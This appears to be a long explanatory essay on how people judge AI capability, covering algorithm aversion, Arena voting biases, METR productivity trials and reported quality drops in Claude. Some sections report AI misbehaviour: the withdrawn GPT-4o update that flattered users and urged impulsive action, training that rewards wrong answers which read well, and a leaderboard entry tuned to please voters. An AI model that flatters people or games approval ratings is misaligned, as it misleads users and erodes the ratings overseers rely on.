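Aversion is also shrinking. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results from two decades of experiments and found an average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. In the most recent years, aversion was close to zero for judgements of competence and performance. Individual results ranged from strong aversion to strong appreciation.

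With current chatbots, trust seems to start high. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a chatbot, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. In one experiment, the last conversation was about the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the chatbot argued for the wrong answer. When participants had received feedback, the chatbot changed the minds of 67% of them if it had been right in the first four conversations and 21% if it had been wrong in all four. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be chance.

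People had good reason to stop trusting an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four, so the low figure of 21% isn't a case of algorithm aversion. In another experiment, where everyone received feedback, chatbots persuaded 83% of people and human advisers persuaded 65%.

People may undervalue a tool even after watching it succeed. In an experiment by Anthis and colleagues, each correct diagram earned 50 cents. People who had seen the tool work nine times out of ten bid only 27 cents a try, although a try was worth 45 cents at that success rate. Their bid would have been a fair price for a tool that works 54% of the time. Those who had seen it fail half the time bid 21 cents, much closer to its value of 25 cents.

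Participants' caution about money may explain some of the shortfall. They also had to write their own prompts, and may have doubted that they could do it as well as the person in the demonstration. But the shortfall was largest for the best tool, so participants apparently gave too little weight to a good record.

### The same work with a different label

Experimenters can test how knowing that a machine did the work affects ratings by showing everyone the same text and changing only the label. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* describes 16 such experiments from 2023 and 2024, with some 27,000 participants. Readers rated creative writing 6.2% lower on average when they believed that AI had written it or helped write it. Neither describing the AI in more human terms nor presenting the work as a collaboration reliably reduced the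 penalty.

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, which reports these experiments, attributes the lower ratings to readers finding the writing less authentic. This is different from thinking that the system writes badly. For example, a reader may find a poem about grief hollow once she learns that its author has never lost anyone, but still think the lines are good.

*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable penalty for the AI label when 254 people read a very short story by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Average ratings on a seven-point scale were 4.72 with a human author's name, 4.52 with the AI's and 4.37 with no author. Ratings were therefore about 4% lower with the AI's name than with the human's, but an experiment of this size can't distinguish that difference from zero or from the 6.2% in the larger project, so the two results are compatible.

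The label had a much larger effect on how long readers thought the story had taken to write, typically 148 minutes if it was labeled as human-written and six if it was labeled as AI-written. Readers who thought a story had taken longer also enjoyed it more. If they judged the author's capability the same way, they would get it backwards, because an author who can write an equally good story in less time is more capable.

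People's ratings of work labelled as AI-generated may also differ from how they act. In an experiment with 654 people, Abel found that readers rated a short story lower when it was labelled as AI-generated, but they spent as long reading it and were willing to pay as much to finish it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) likewise report in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* that messages about public policy changed readers' opinions whether or not they were labelled as AI-generated.

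Labeling text as AI-generated can even make readers worse at telling true statements from false ones. The Debrief describes an experiment in which 433 people rated the credibility of health posts. A notice that AI had generated the post lowered the ratings of accurate posts but often raised the ratings of inaccurate ones.

Labeling a reply as AI-written can have a small effect compared with the difference in quality between AI and human replies. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* cites nine studies in which people found identical AI replies more empathic when they believed a human had written them. But when raters compare replies to patients that AI and doctors actually wrote, they usually prefer the AI's. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a meta-analysis, puts AI's advantage in expressed empathy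 at about one standard deviation. This may be somewhat too high, because chatbots' replies tend to be much longer than doctors', and length impresses readers.

### The AI effect

People often stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine masters it. This is known as the AI effect, and a saying called Tesler's theorem sums it up as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." For example, after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics said that it had won by brute-force calculation and understood nothing.

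The critics had a point, because Deep Blue could beat Kasparov and do nothing else. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence, and might get bored and ask to talk about poetry instead. Anyone who had shared his guess learned that a machine can play superb chess without general intelligence. They were right to change their mind about what chess skill shows in a machine, but they didn't have to change their mind about human players. In lens-model terms, chess skill can be a valid cue to wider ability in people but not in machines.

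People sometimes decide that a task doesn't require intelligence after a machine does it. This is fair when the critic can name something the task was supposed to require and the machine lacks. If the only new fact is that a machine succeeded, the critic has just changed the standard. A common example is the argument "We know how it works, so it isn't intelligent." But understanding a system doesn't make it less capable, and knowing how Deep Blue searched for moves didn't help anyone beat it.

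Most of the evidence for the AI effect is anecdotes and remarks by AI researchers, who have reason to feel they get too little credit. The effect is also more about what people call intelligent than about what they think a system can do. A person can deny that a chess program is intelligent and still expect to lose to it. The denial leads her to underrate the program only if she also infers that something without "real" intelligence will fail at other tasks. That inference was right for Deep Blue, but it is much riskier for a language model, because the same model may write programs, translate contracts and prove theorems.

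### Impressions that have gone out of date

In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that a system trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He thought no text explained anything so obvious. Within about a year, chatbots trained on text could say what would happen to the object.

Judgements of AI's mathematical ability went out of date even faster. In March 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich reported that leading models had earned less than 5% of the points on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for full proofs. In July, unreleased models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. By autumn 2026, AI systems were proving open research problems, and proof-checking software had verified some of the proofs step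 by step.

The ETH Zurich researchers correctly measured the models available in March. But someone who read about their result and still believed in August that AI couldn't write proofs was underrating the best systems. LeCun's mistake was different because his claim covered every future system of a certain type. Specialists' numerical forecasts of AI progress have often been too low as well.

Most people don't follow such results. They judge by the assistant they last used, which may be an old one or a free version weaker than the paid one. They may also have given it a vague prompt or used it without the tools it needed. If it failed at something easy, projection would lead them to expect even less of it on harder tasks.

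Frequent users think better of AI systems. In October 2023, 508 people in Germany read an accurate conversation between a user and a chatbot about sunscreen, and those who used chatbots more often found the chatbot more trustworthy. Using chatbots may have improved their opinion, or people who already thought well of chatbots may have used them more. General familiarity with technology doesn't seem to be enough to improve people's opinion of AI. According to *AI aversion or appreciation?*, aversion to AI is stronger in countries where more people are educated and online.

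Low impressions of an AI system can outlast high ones because users who give up on a system stop testing it. Suppose an assistant succeeds for 80 of the 100 people who try it on a spreadsheet, and the other 20 give up on it. A year later, it succeeds 95% of the time. The 80 who kept using it have had many chances to correct their impressions, including any that were too high, but the 20 who gave up will still tell colleagues that it can't do spreadsheets.

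### Were the low impressions right?

People with low impressions of AI systems were arguably often right about what mattered to them, whether they could rely on the system at work. An assistant that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a 20-step job without a mistake only 36% of the time, if the errors are independent and it doesn't catch them. Programmers in the Purdue study had good reason to distrust ChatGPT, since about half of its answers contained misinformation. Marcoccia and colleagues also recorded made-up answers from newer models, in 2026.

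This reply is a good defence of narrow claims, such as "it invents too many references for me to use it in court", but a poor defence of "it can't do legal research", which people often say when they mean the narrower thing. The narrow claim is easier to recheck when a new model comes out.

The sceptic's point also helps explain how AI could prove new theorems while people still caught it making mistakes at the office. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt. In 100 attempts it has a 63% chance of producing at least one correct proof, and proof-checking software can easily reject the failures. A lawyer who asks for a summary of a contract has no such software and has to check the summary by reading the contract herself, so a system that fails even one time in ten may save her little work.

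## Do errors cancel when many impressions are pooled?

One person's impression of an AI system depends on what they asked it and on their own tastes. Averaging many people's impressions should cancel much of the resulting error, as it did when the average of 415 guesses at a man's weight was within a pound of his actual weight. The best-known attempt to pool impressions of AI systems is Arena, a public voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. It began as a PhD research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and had gathered more than five million votes by February 2026.

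A visitor to Arena types a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations can't influence it.

### From votes to ratings

Arena's *FAQ* explains that the site turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that resembles the Elo system in chess. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that a voter prefers A is:

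P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

If model A leads model B by 100 points, A should win about 64% of the votes that pick a winner. With a 400-point lead, it should win about 91%. Arena fits one set of ratings to all the votes together, so it can rank two models that voters have never compared directly.

Only the differences between ratings matter, because adding 100 points to every model's rating would leave the predictions unchanged. The ratings are therefore meant to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. They aren't calibrated, so a reader can't tell from a rating of 1,400 how often a model's answers are correct.

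### Random error and shared bias

Suppose that each judge's estimate of a system's success rate is off by a bias that all the judges have in common, plus a random error of the judge's own. Averaging the estimates of n independent judges divides the variance of the random errors by n but leaves the bias as it was:

expected squared error = bias² + variance/n

If a system succeeds 60% of the time and judges guess 70% on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the bias is 10 points and the variance is 400. The table gives the typical error, the square root of the expected squared error.

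| Number of judges | Typical error with the bias | Typical error without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4 points | 20 points |
| 25 | 10.8 points | 4 points |
| 10,000 | 10.0 points | 0.2 points |

Ten thousand judges would give an average estimate of 70%, with a margin of error of less than half a point, but that average would still be ten points too high. The margin of error is calculated from how much the judges disagree, so it can't include a mistake they all make.

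A shared bias does less damage to a ranking, because overrating every model by the same amount leaves their order unchanged. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found a bias of roughly this kind in 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. In fourteen pairs of unchanged models that came up often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed flat in 2024.

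The same voters became harsher over time, so newcomers can't explain the whole change. Chen and colleagues think voters' standards rose as they got used to better models, or that voters became better at noticing flaws. Voters may also have started asking harder questions, though the trend remained when the researchers controlled for several measures of difficulty. People often complain that an assistant has become stupider. Sometimes its developer has changed it, but the users may just have got used to something better.

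Since the drift was similar for all the models, the researchers could estimate it from votes on other pairs and subtract it. This cut the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 percentage points to 0.19. Collecting more votes on the same pair could not have removed the drift. Only biases that help some models more than others distort a ranking, and those are harder to remove.

### Length, formatting and cheerfulness

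LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) measures how much voters' preference for long, formatted answers affects the ranking. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, added four features to its rating calculation: the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages. The calculation estimates how much each feature helps an answer win and bases the models' ratings on what style doesn't explain. Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient eight times that of lists, the second largest.

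Once LMSYS controlled for these features, Grok-2 mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The model in first place stayed there, and most others near the top moved by three places or fewer. So style could easily mislead someone choosing between two models in the middle of the ranking, though it did not determine the ranking as a whole.

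The correction may also go too far. A longer answer is sometimes better because it works through the problem step by step, and the correction would score a model that does this too low. LMSYS acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of length from the effect of quality without an experiment that deliberately varies length.

Tone also matters. When Arena classified answers by mood, very positive ones beat neutral ones 64% of the time, the same win rate a 100-point rating lead would give. The positive answers may also have been better in other ways. Very negative answers beat neutral ones slightly more often than not, probably because some people ask chatbots to insult them for fun.

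*Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Asking for a separate accuracy score improved the judgments of AI evaluators but made no significant difference to those of crowd workers. If voters miss an error because the answer is easy to read, most of them will probably miss it, so counting more votes won't help.

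### Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its rating of 1,417 on the voting site, which put it in second place. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), researchers then found in the fine print that Meta had entered an "experimental chat version" that was optimized for conversation and that the public couldn't download. The site's operators said Meta should have made this clearer, and they published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. Its answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

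The version that Meta had actually released then entered the ranking and came 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later said in an interview quoted by The Decoder that the company's published results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

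Length and formatting account for little of the gap between the two versions. When Arena corrected for them, the experimental version fell only from second place to fifth. It also dropped when Arena controlled for mood and emojis, so its tone helped it too. The rest of the gap may come from kinds of charm that nobody measured, or from better answers.

Task benchmarks give some idea of which rank was more accurate. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released version 15th of the 101 models Epoch was tracking at the time. Arena had rated about 240 public models by then, so 32nd place there may be a similar standing. If so, voters' ranking of the released version roughly matched the benchmarks, and they overrated the version tuned to please them.

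### The best of 27 tries

For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected samples of the site's contests and found that Meta had tested 27 unnamed models there in a single month before the release. Companies did not have to publish the scores of models they tested privately, so a company could enter many versions and release only the one that scored best.

Some of the winner's lead will be luck. To show this, the researchers entered two identical copies of a small model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the scores gave no evidence of a real difference. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that publishes the higher of two scores benefits from this kind of chance difference. A margin of 20 points corresponds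 to a standard deviation of about 10. With that much chance variation in each score, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

The two sides disagree about how large the effect is in practice. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena objects that these figures come from a simulation and depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. Its own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it says even this gain disappears as new votes come in. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models, and Arena sells evaluations to AI companies.

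New votes remove the luck, but private testing also helps a company learn what voters like. If Meta's 27 versions were equally capable and differed only in manner, the one with the most appealing manner would win, and it would keep its lead however many new votes came in. Arena argues that private testing helps companies identify their best models, which is true to the extent that voters prefer better answers.

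Companies can also train on the conversations that the site shares with them. Singh and colleagues found that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test with Arena-style questions. The benefit on other tasks was limited. Arena points out that an AI judge scores ArenaHard, so the result doesn't directly show what human voters would have preferred.

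### How Arena works in 2026

Companies can still test several unnamed versions on the site. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026) requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it is ranked. If those votes came before the model's release, its score is preliminary until it receives enough new ones. A company that wants a public score before the full release must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. Meta's experimental version would not have met this requirement.

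A thousand votes against equally strong opponents give a margin of error of about three percentage points in a model's win rate, or about 22 points in its rating. Leading models are often closer than that. Chen and colleagues cite research from 2026 in which removing a handful of votes changed which model came first.

Arena also keeps finding new biases. In 2026 it began turning some ordinary chats into contests between two models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters in these contests favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. Arena now corrects for both, as it does for style. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival voting site that also corrects for how long the answers take to load. But such corrections only work for biases that somebody has thought of and can measure, and errors that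 voters failed to notice are far harder for a program to count than the words in an answer.

Perhaps for this reason, Arena has started to use evidence other than votes. In June 2026 it launched a ranking for agentic tasks that draws on what happens during the work, such as whether users download the resulting files or have to try again. In October Arena changed one of its measures to count how often an agent's commands fail because of the agent's own mistakes. Charming the user doesn't prevent these failures, though the measure still depends on judgment because an AI judge decides which ones count.

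There is little direct evidence on how well Arena's 2026 rankings agree with task benchmarks. They are bound to agree fairly well about models from different years, as different tests do. Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model on Arena in August 2024 would have scored 78% against a typical one from May 2023. It is much less certain that the rankings and benchmarks agree about the leading models of a single month.

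Developers often use AI judges as cheap substitutes for human voters, but Feuer et al. (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found that these judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of knowledge, safety or the ability to follow instructions. Human voters may do better because they know what they wanted when they asked the question. Many of their requests, such as one for a funnier wedding speech, also have no right answer, and for these a vote may be more informative than a test.

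### When approval becomes the target

Developers also use people's approval to train models. The model writes answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers like the highly rated ones more likely. This works well as long as the easiest way to get a higher rating is to give a better answer.

Suppose raters approve of 90% of right answers, 70% of wrong answers that read well and 30% of wrong answers that read badly. A model is right 60% of the time, and its wrong answers all read badly, so its approval rate is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 30 = 66%. If training corrects half of its errors, approval rises to 78%. If training corrects none of them but makes them all read well, approval rises to 82%. The second change raises approval more and is probably easier to make.

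The change also makes approval less useful as evidence. Before it, raters approved of right answers three times as often as wrong ones. Afterwards, they approved of 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. So someone who found ratings informative for the old model would trust them too much for the new one.

A little bias in the ratings can have a large effect on the model. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that having less than 1% of the training data favor a format was enough to create a significant bias towards it. A human voter who slightly prefers bulleted lists will still choose a much better answer without one. But a model in training repeatedly gets the same small reward for lists, and may end up putting them everywhere.

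Pooling impressions doesn't cancel the effect of flattery, even when users disagree with one another. If half of a chatbot's users think a diet works and half think it doesn't, their votes on that question would cancel out. But if each user gives a thumbs-up when the chatbot agrees with them, the pooled ratings favor a chatbot that tells each half what it already believes.

### The GPT-4o update

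In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

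Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests, has experienced staff talk to the model, and gives it to a small number of users to compare with the old version. For this update, the automated tests generally looked good and the users seemed to like it, but some of the experienced staff said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, so it had to choose between the good results and the staff's unease, and it released the update.

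OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. By Sunday it had seen enough early usage and feedback to know that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The people in the small trial were presumably much like those who used the update that weekend, yet the trial favored the model. One possible reason is that flattery is hard to notice in a single reply. A user who is told that her business plan is brilliant may well agree at first, but she gets suspicious when her next three plans get the same praise, or when other people post the praise that their own bad ideas received. In its first statement on the episode, OpenAI likewise said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered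 how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The episode is therefore evidence against pooling quick reactions, and to some extent evidence for listening to people who have spent a long time with a model. A few testers noticed something that didn't show up in the automated tests or in trials with a larger group of users. OpenAI concluded that it should have paid more attention to those testers, and has committed to blocking releases based on such judgments even when user trials look good.

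But none of the testers explicitly identified the problem as flattery, though some were concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI also doesn't say how often its testers feel that something is off about an update that turns out to be fine. If they feel this about half of all updates, their unease about this one was weak evidence of a problem. The testers were also judging the model's behavior, not its skill at mathematics or coding, so we can't infer much from their success here about how well they would judge its capability.

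## Are heavy users and specialists better judges?

Experience with AI and expertise in a task help people notice different problems. OpenAI's experienced testers sensed a problem with GPT-4o that a larger group of users missed. But a translator who has never used a chatbot can find mistakes in its Portuguese that a heavy user who doesn't read the language can't, though the heavy user may know that its translations get worse towards the end of a long document.

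People also confuse how good a system is with how well they work with it. A programmer may be right that an assistant writes good code but wrong that it saves her time, because explaining the job, waiting for the code and reading it all take time too. Much of the evidence on experienced users is about their own work with AI, so it shows only indirectly how well they judge the system itself.

### METR's first trial

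*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial by METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do. Between February and June 2025, 16 programmers completed 246 tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. When it was, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, but they could choose not to use AI.

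Tasks took the programmers 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%.

They could tell long tasks from short ones, but they were wrong about whether AI made the work faster or slower. Their predictions of how long each task would take correlated 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't.

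Outside experts did no better. Becker and colleagues gave 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts a detailed description of the trial and offered them money for accurate predictions. On average, the economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and the machine learning experts 38%. They had some reason to be optimistic, because earlier experiments had found speed-ups of 21% and 56% on programming exercises. But those exercises were small and self-contained, while the projects in the trial averaged over a million lines of code, and the programmers already knew them well.

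Screen recordings may help explain why the programmers didn't notice the slowdown. With AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time feel shorter. No one did the same task with and without AI, so they couldn't compare the times directly.

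The size of the slowdown is very uncertain because there were only 16 programmers, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%. Even if the true figure was 2%, the programmers' estimate was off by 22 points. Inexperience with Cursor doesn't seem to explain the result, since the programmers who had used it before, fewer than half of the group, were slowed down about as much as the others.

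A participant raised a different objection in the post *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*. This programmer had not submitted tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. If others did the same, the trial missed some of the tasks on which AI helped most. These omissions might also explain part of the programmers' misjudgment, if they were thinking of all their recent work when they estimated how much time AI had saved them.

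The trial doesn't show that the programmers overrated the AI's ability to write code. Becker and colleagues found preliminary evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often get the core of such tasks right but left out documentation and tests that the projects required. A programmer impressed by the core may have judged it correctly but forgotten how long the rest took.

### The second trial

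The first trial found the slowdown with tools from early 2025. In August of that year, METR began another trial with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals included a small slowdown.

METR thinks these figures are probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it, a saving of 90%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave programmers less reason to put up with working without AI. The recorded times had also become less reliable, because programmers often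 worked on something else while an AI agent finished the task.

An outside analysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates speed-ups of 5% to 25%, depending on the tasks and programmers included. METR believes AI was probably speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. It is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and others in which every programmer gets the same task.

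The more convinced a programmer is that AI helps her, the fewer tasks she will do without it. Her conviction may be correct, but it becomes harder to check because she has less unassisted work to compare against.

In a METR (2026) survey of 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers, conducted between February and April, heavier and more experienced AI users reported larger gains in the value of their work. Across all respondents, the median person said they worked three times as fast with AI, but the median answers for how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. The heavier and more experienced users may have learned to use AI better, or people who think AI helps them may use it more.

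METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that knowing about the first trial made its staff more realistic, but accepts that they may have overcorrected. Some of the highest claims look inflated. Seven respondents gave answers of ten times or more to at least two of the questions about value, and METR concluded that the two whose public work it could inspect had both overstated their gains.

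As of May 2026, the only study METR knew of that had measured both real and believed gains in the same people was its own first trial. So nobody can say whether users of current tools misjudge their gains by as much as the 16 programmers in that trial did.

### Logic problems with ChatGPT

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 Americans to judge both ChatGPT and their own work with it. Participants worked on 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test using ChatGPT running on GPT-4o, and had to send it at least one prompt per problem. The table shows how many problems they thought they or ChatGPT would solve, and how many they afterwards thought could have been solved.

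| | Estimate before | Estimate after | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant with ChatGPT | 16.0 | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| ChatGPT alone | 16.5 | 17.7 | 13.7 |
| Participant without ChatGPT | 11.6 | 11.6 | 9.5 |

The last score comes from 3,543 other people who had solved the same problems without help.

After the test, participants overestimated ChatGPT's score by about four points, and their own score when using it by about as much. The two errors are similar partly because ChatGPT did most of the work. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that people rarely sent more than one prompt per problem, and often copied in the question and accepted the answer.

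Using ChatGPT for 20 problems made people's estimates of it worse. They went from one problem to the next without learning whether they had been right, so they only gained more exposure to its explanations. The averages for ChatGPT alone are a little unreliable, because the answers vary more than is possible on a scale that ends at 20, so a few people must have typed higher numbers. But the estimates also rose, by 1.2 and 1.7 points, in two groups whose answers show no sign of this.

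Participants had a better idea of how much ChatGPT had helped. They thought it had added 4.9 points to their score, and they actually scored 3.5 points higher than people who worked without it.

Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in the university's article that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". The evidence for this is weak. Participants rated their technical understanding of AI, their ability to appraise it critically and their practical skill with it. Only technical understanding was reliably related to overestimating one's score, with a correlation of 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. People who rate themselves generously would tend to score high on both measures. Participants also rated their understanding after the test, so those who thought they had done well may have felt more knowledgeable. People who call themselves knowledgeable about AI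 are therefore not necessarily better judges of their work with it, but the study doesn't show that learning about AI makes anyone a worse judge.

The overestimation itself appeared again in a second experiment with 452 people, about half of whom worked without AI. The researchers offered participants a bonus for accurately estimating their own scores, but those who used ChatGPT still overestimated theirs (Dolan, 2025, *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*).

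### Doctors and planted errors

The participants in the Aalto experiments were not logicians. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a summer 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had both medical expertise and 20 hours of training in AI. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

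The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, again running on GPT-4o. Half the doctors got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the patients. About 70% of doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarizes medical research.

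Doctors with unaltered advice ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors with partly flawed advice. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where the advice had no errors, the second group got about 62% of the cases with flawed advice right. These doctors usually reached the right diagnosis despite bad advice, but it misled them often enough to be dangerous.

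All the doctors had taken the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped. They also had some reason to trust ChatGPT, because the unaltered recommendations were mostly good and nobody had warned them about the planted errors. Missing these errors doesn't mean the doctors overrated ChatGPT in general, and the same caveat applies to the film questions that Marcoccia and colleagues chose. But a doctor who consults ChatGPT needs to catch its errors, and in this trial medical expertise and AI training weren't enough.

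### Spotting AI-written text

Experience with AI helps people recognize its prose. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid people to tell articles from American newspapers and magazines apart from an equal number written by language models.

Of the first five readers Russell and colleagues recruited, four rarely or never used language models for writing. These four caught 57% of the AI-written articles but also called about 52% of the human-written ones AI, which is barely better than chance. Yet they rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average. The fifth reader, who edited AI-written text every day, got almost everything right. The researchers then recruited four more people with backgrounds similar to the fifth reader's, and all of them did well too. The majority vote of these five frequent users was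 wrong on one of 300 articles.

The inexperienced readers took any fancy word as a sign of AI and correct grammar as a sign of a human author. The frequent users had learned how valid each cue was, in lens-model terms. They knew which words the models overused, such as "crucial" and "testament", and that people make more grammatical mistakes than models do.

The five readers' skill didn't always carry over to a new model. One caught between 87% and 100% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 17% of those by OpenAI's o1-Pro, because this reader took an informal style as a sign of human writing. When o1-Pro was instructed to sound more human, the same reader caught none. Another reader relied heavily on words ChatGPT uses often and had never used Claude. In the batch with Claude's articles, this reader mistook 30% of the human-written articles for AI writing. These lapses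 didn't show in the majority vote because the other readers didn't share them.

Nine readers is a very small sample, and the models are now old. Recognizing a model's style is also a different skill from judging its capability, and someone could be excellent at one but poor at the other.

### When users say a system has gotten worse

Regular users can better judge whether a system has changed because they give it similar work every day. In August and early September 2025, many Claude users complained that its answers had gotten worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the problem looked at first like normal variation. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reports that the company had found the causes by September 12. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists three faults: Anthropic's systems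 had sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code into some answers, and selected lower-quality responses too often. The company admitted it had taken too long to notice the problem.

Users were right again in the spring of 2026, when they complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. On March 4 the company reduced how much the tool reasoned by default. From March 26 a bug made it keep discarding its earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour. On April 16 Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the tool's code worse. At first neither the company's tests nor its employees' use of the tool reproduced the problems. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests on the April instruction,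 and one showed a 3% drop.

Some of these complaints are better evidence of users' judgment than others. Anthropic had announced the March 4 change inside the program, so some people may have read the notice before they felt the tool was less intelligent. Anthropic did not know about the bug, so users who complained that Claude Code had become forgetful had noticed this for themselves.

Heavy users were better at noticing that Claude had got worse than at explaining why. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes widespread speculation that Anthropic had deliberately weakened Claude to cut costs or to free up computing power for its next models. The company denied this. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also called *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the complaints were justified but that the faults were in the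 software around the models rather than in the models themselves.

Complaints that turned out to be baseless are harder to find. The nearest case concerns Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. In October 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that the Codex team had found several small problems and gradual shifts in the tool's behavior, some of them encouraged by new features, but no single large problem that would explain a steady decline. But johnzfitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine* describes a fault that had been in the program since October 1 and that the team had missed, though it may have had little to do with the complaints.

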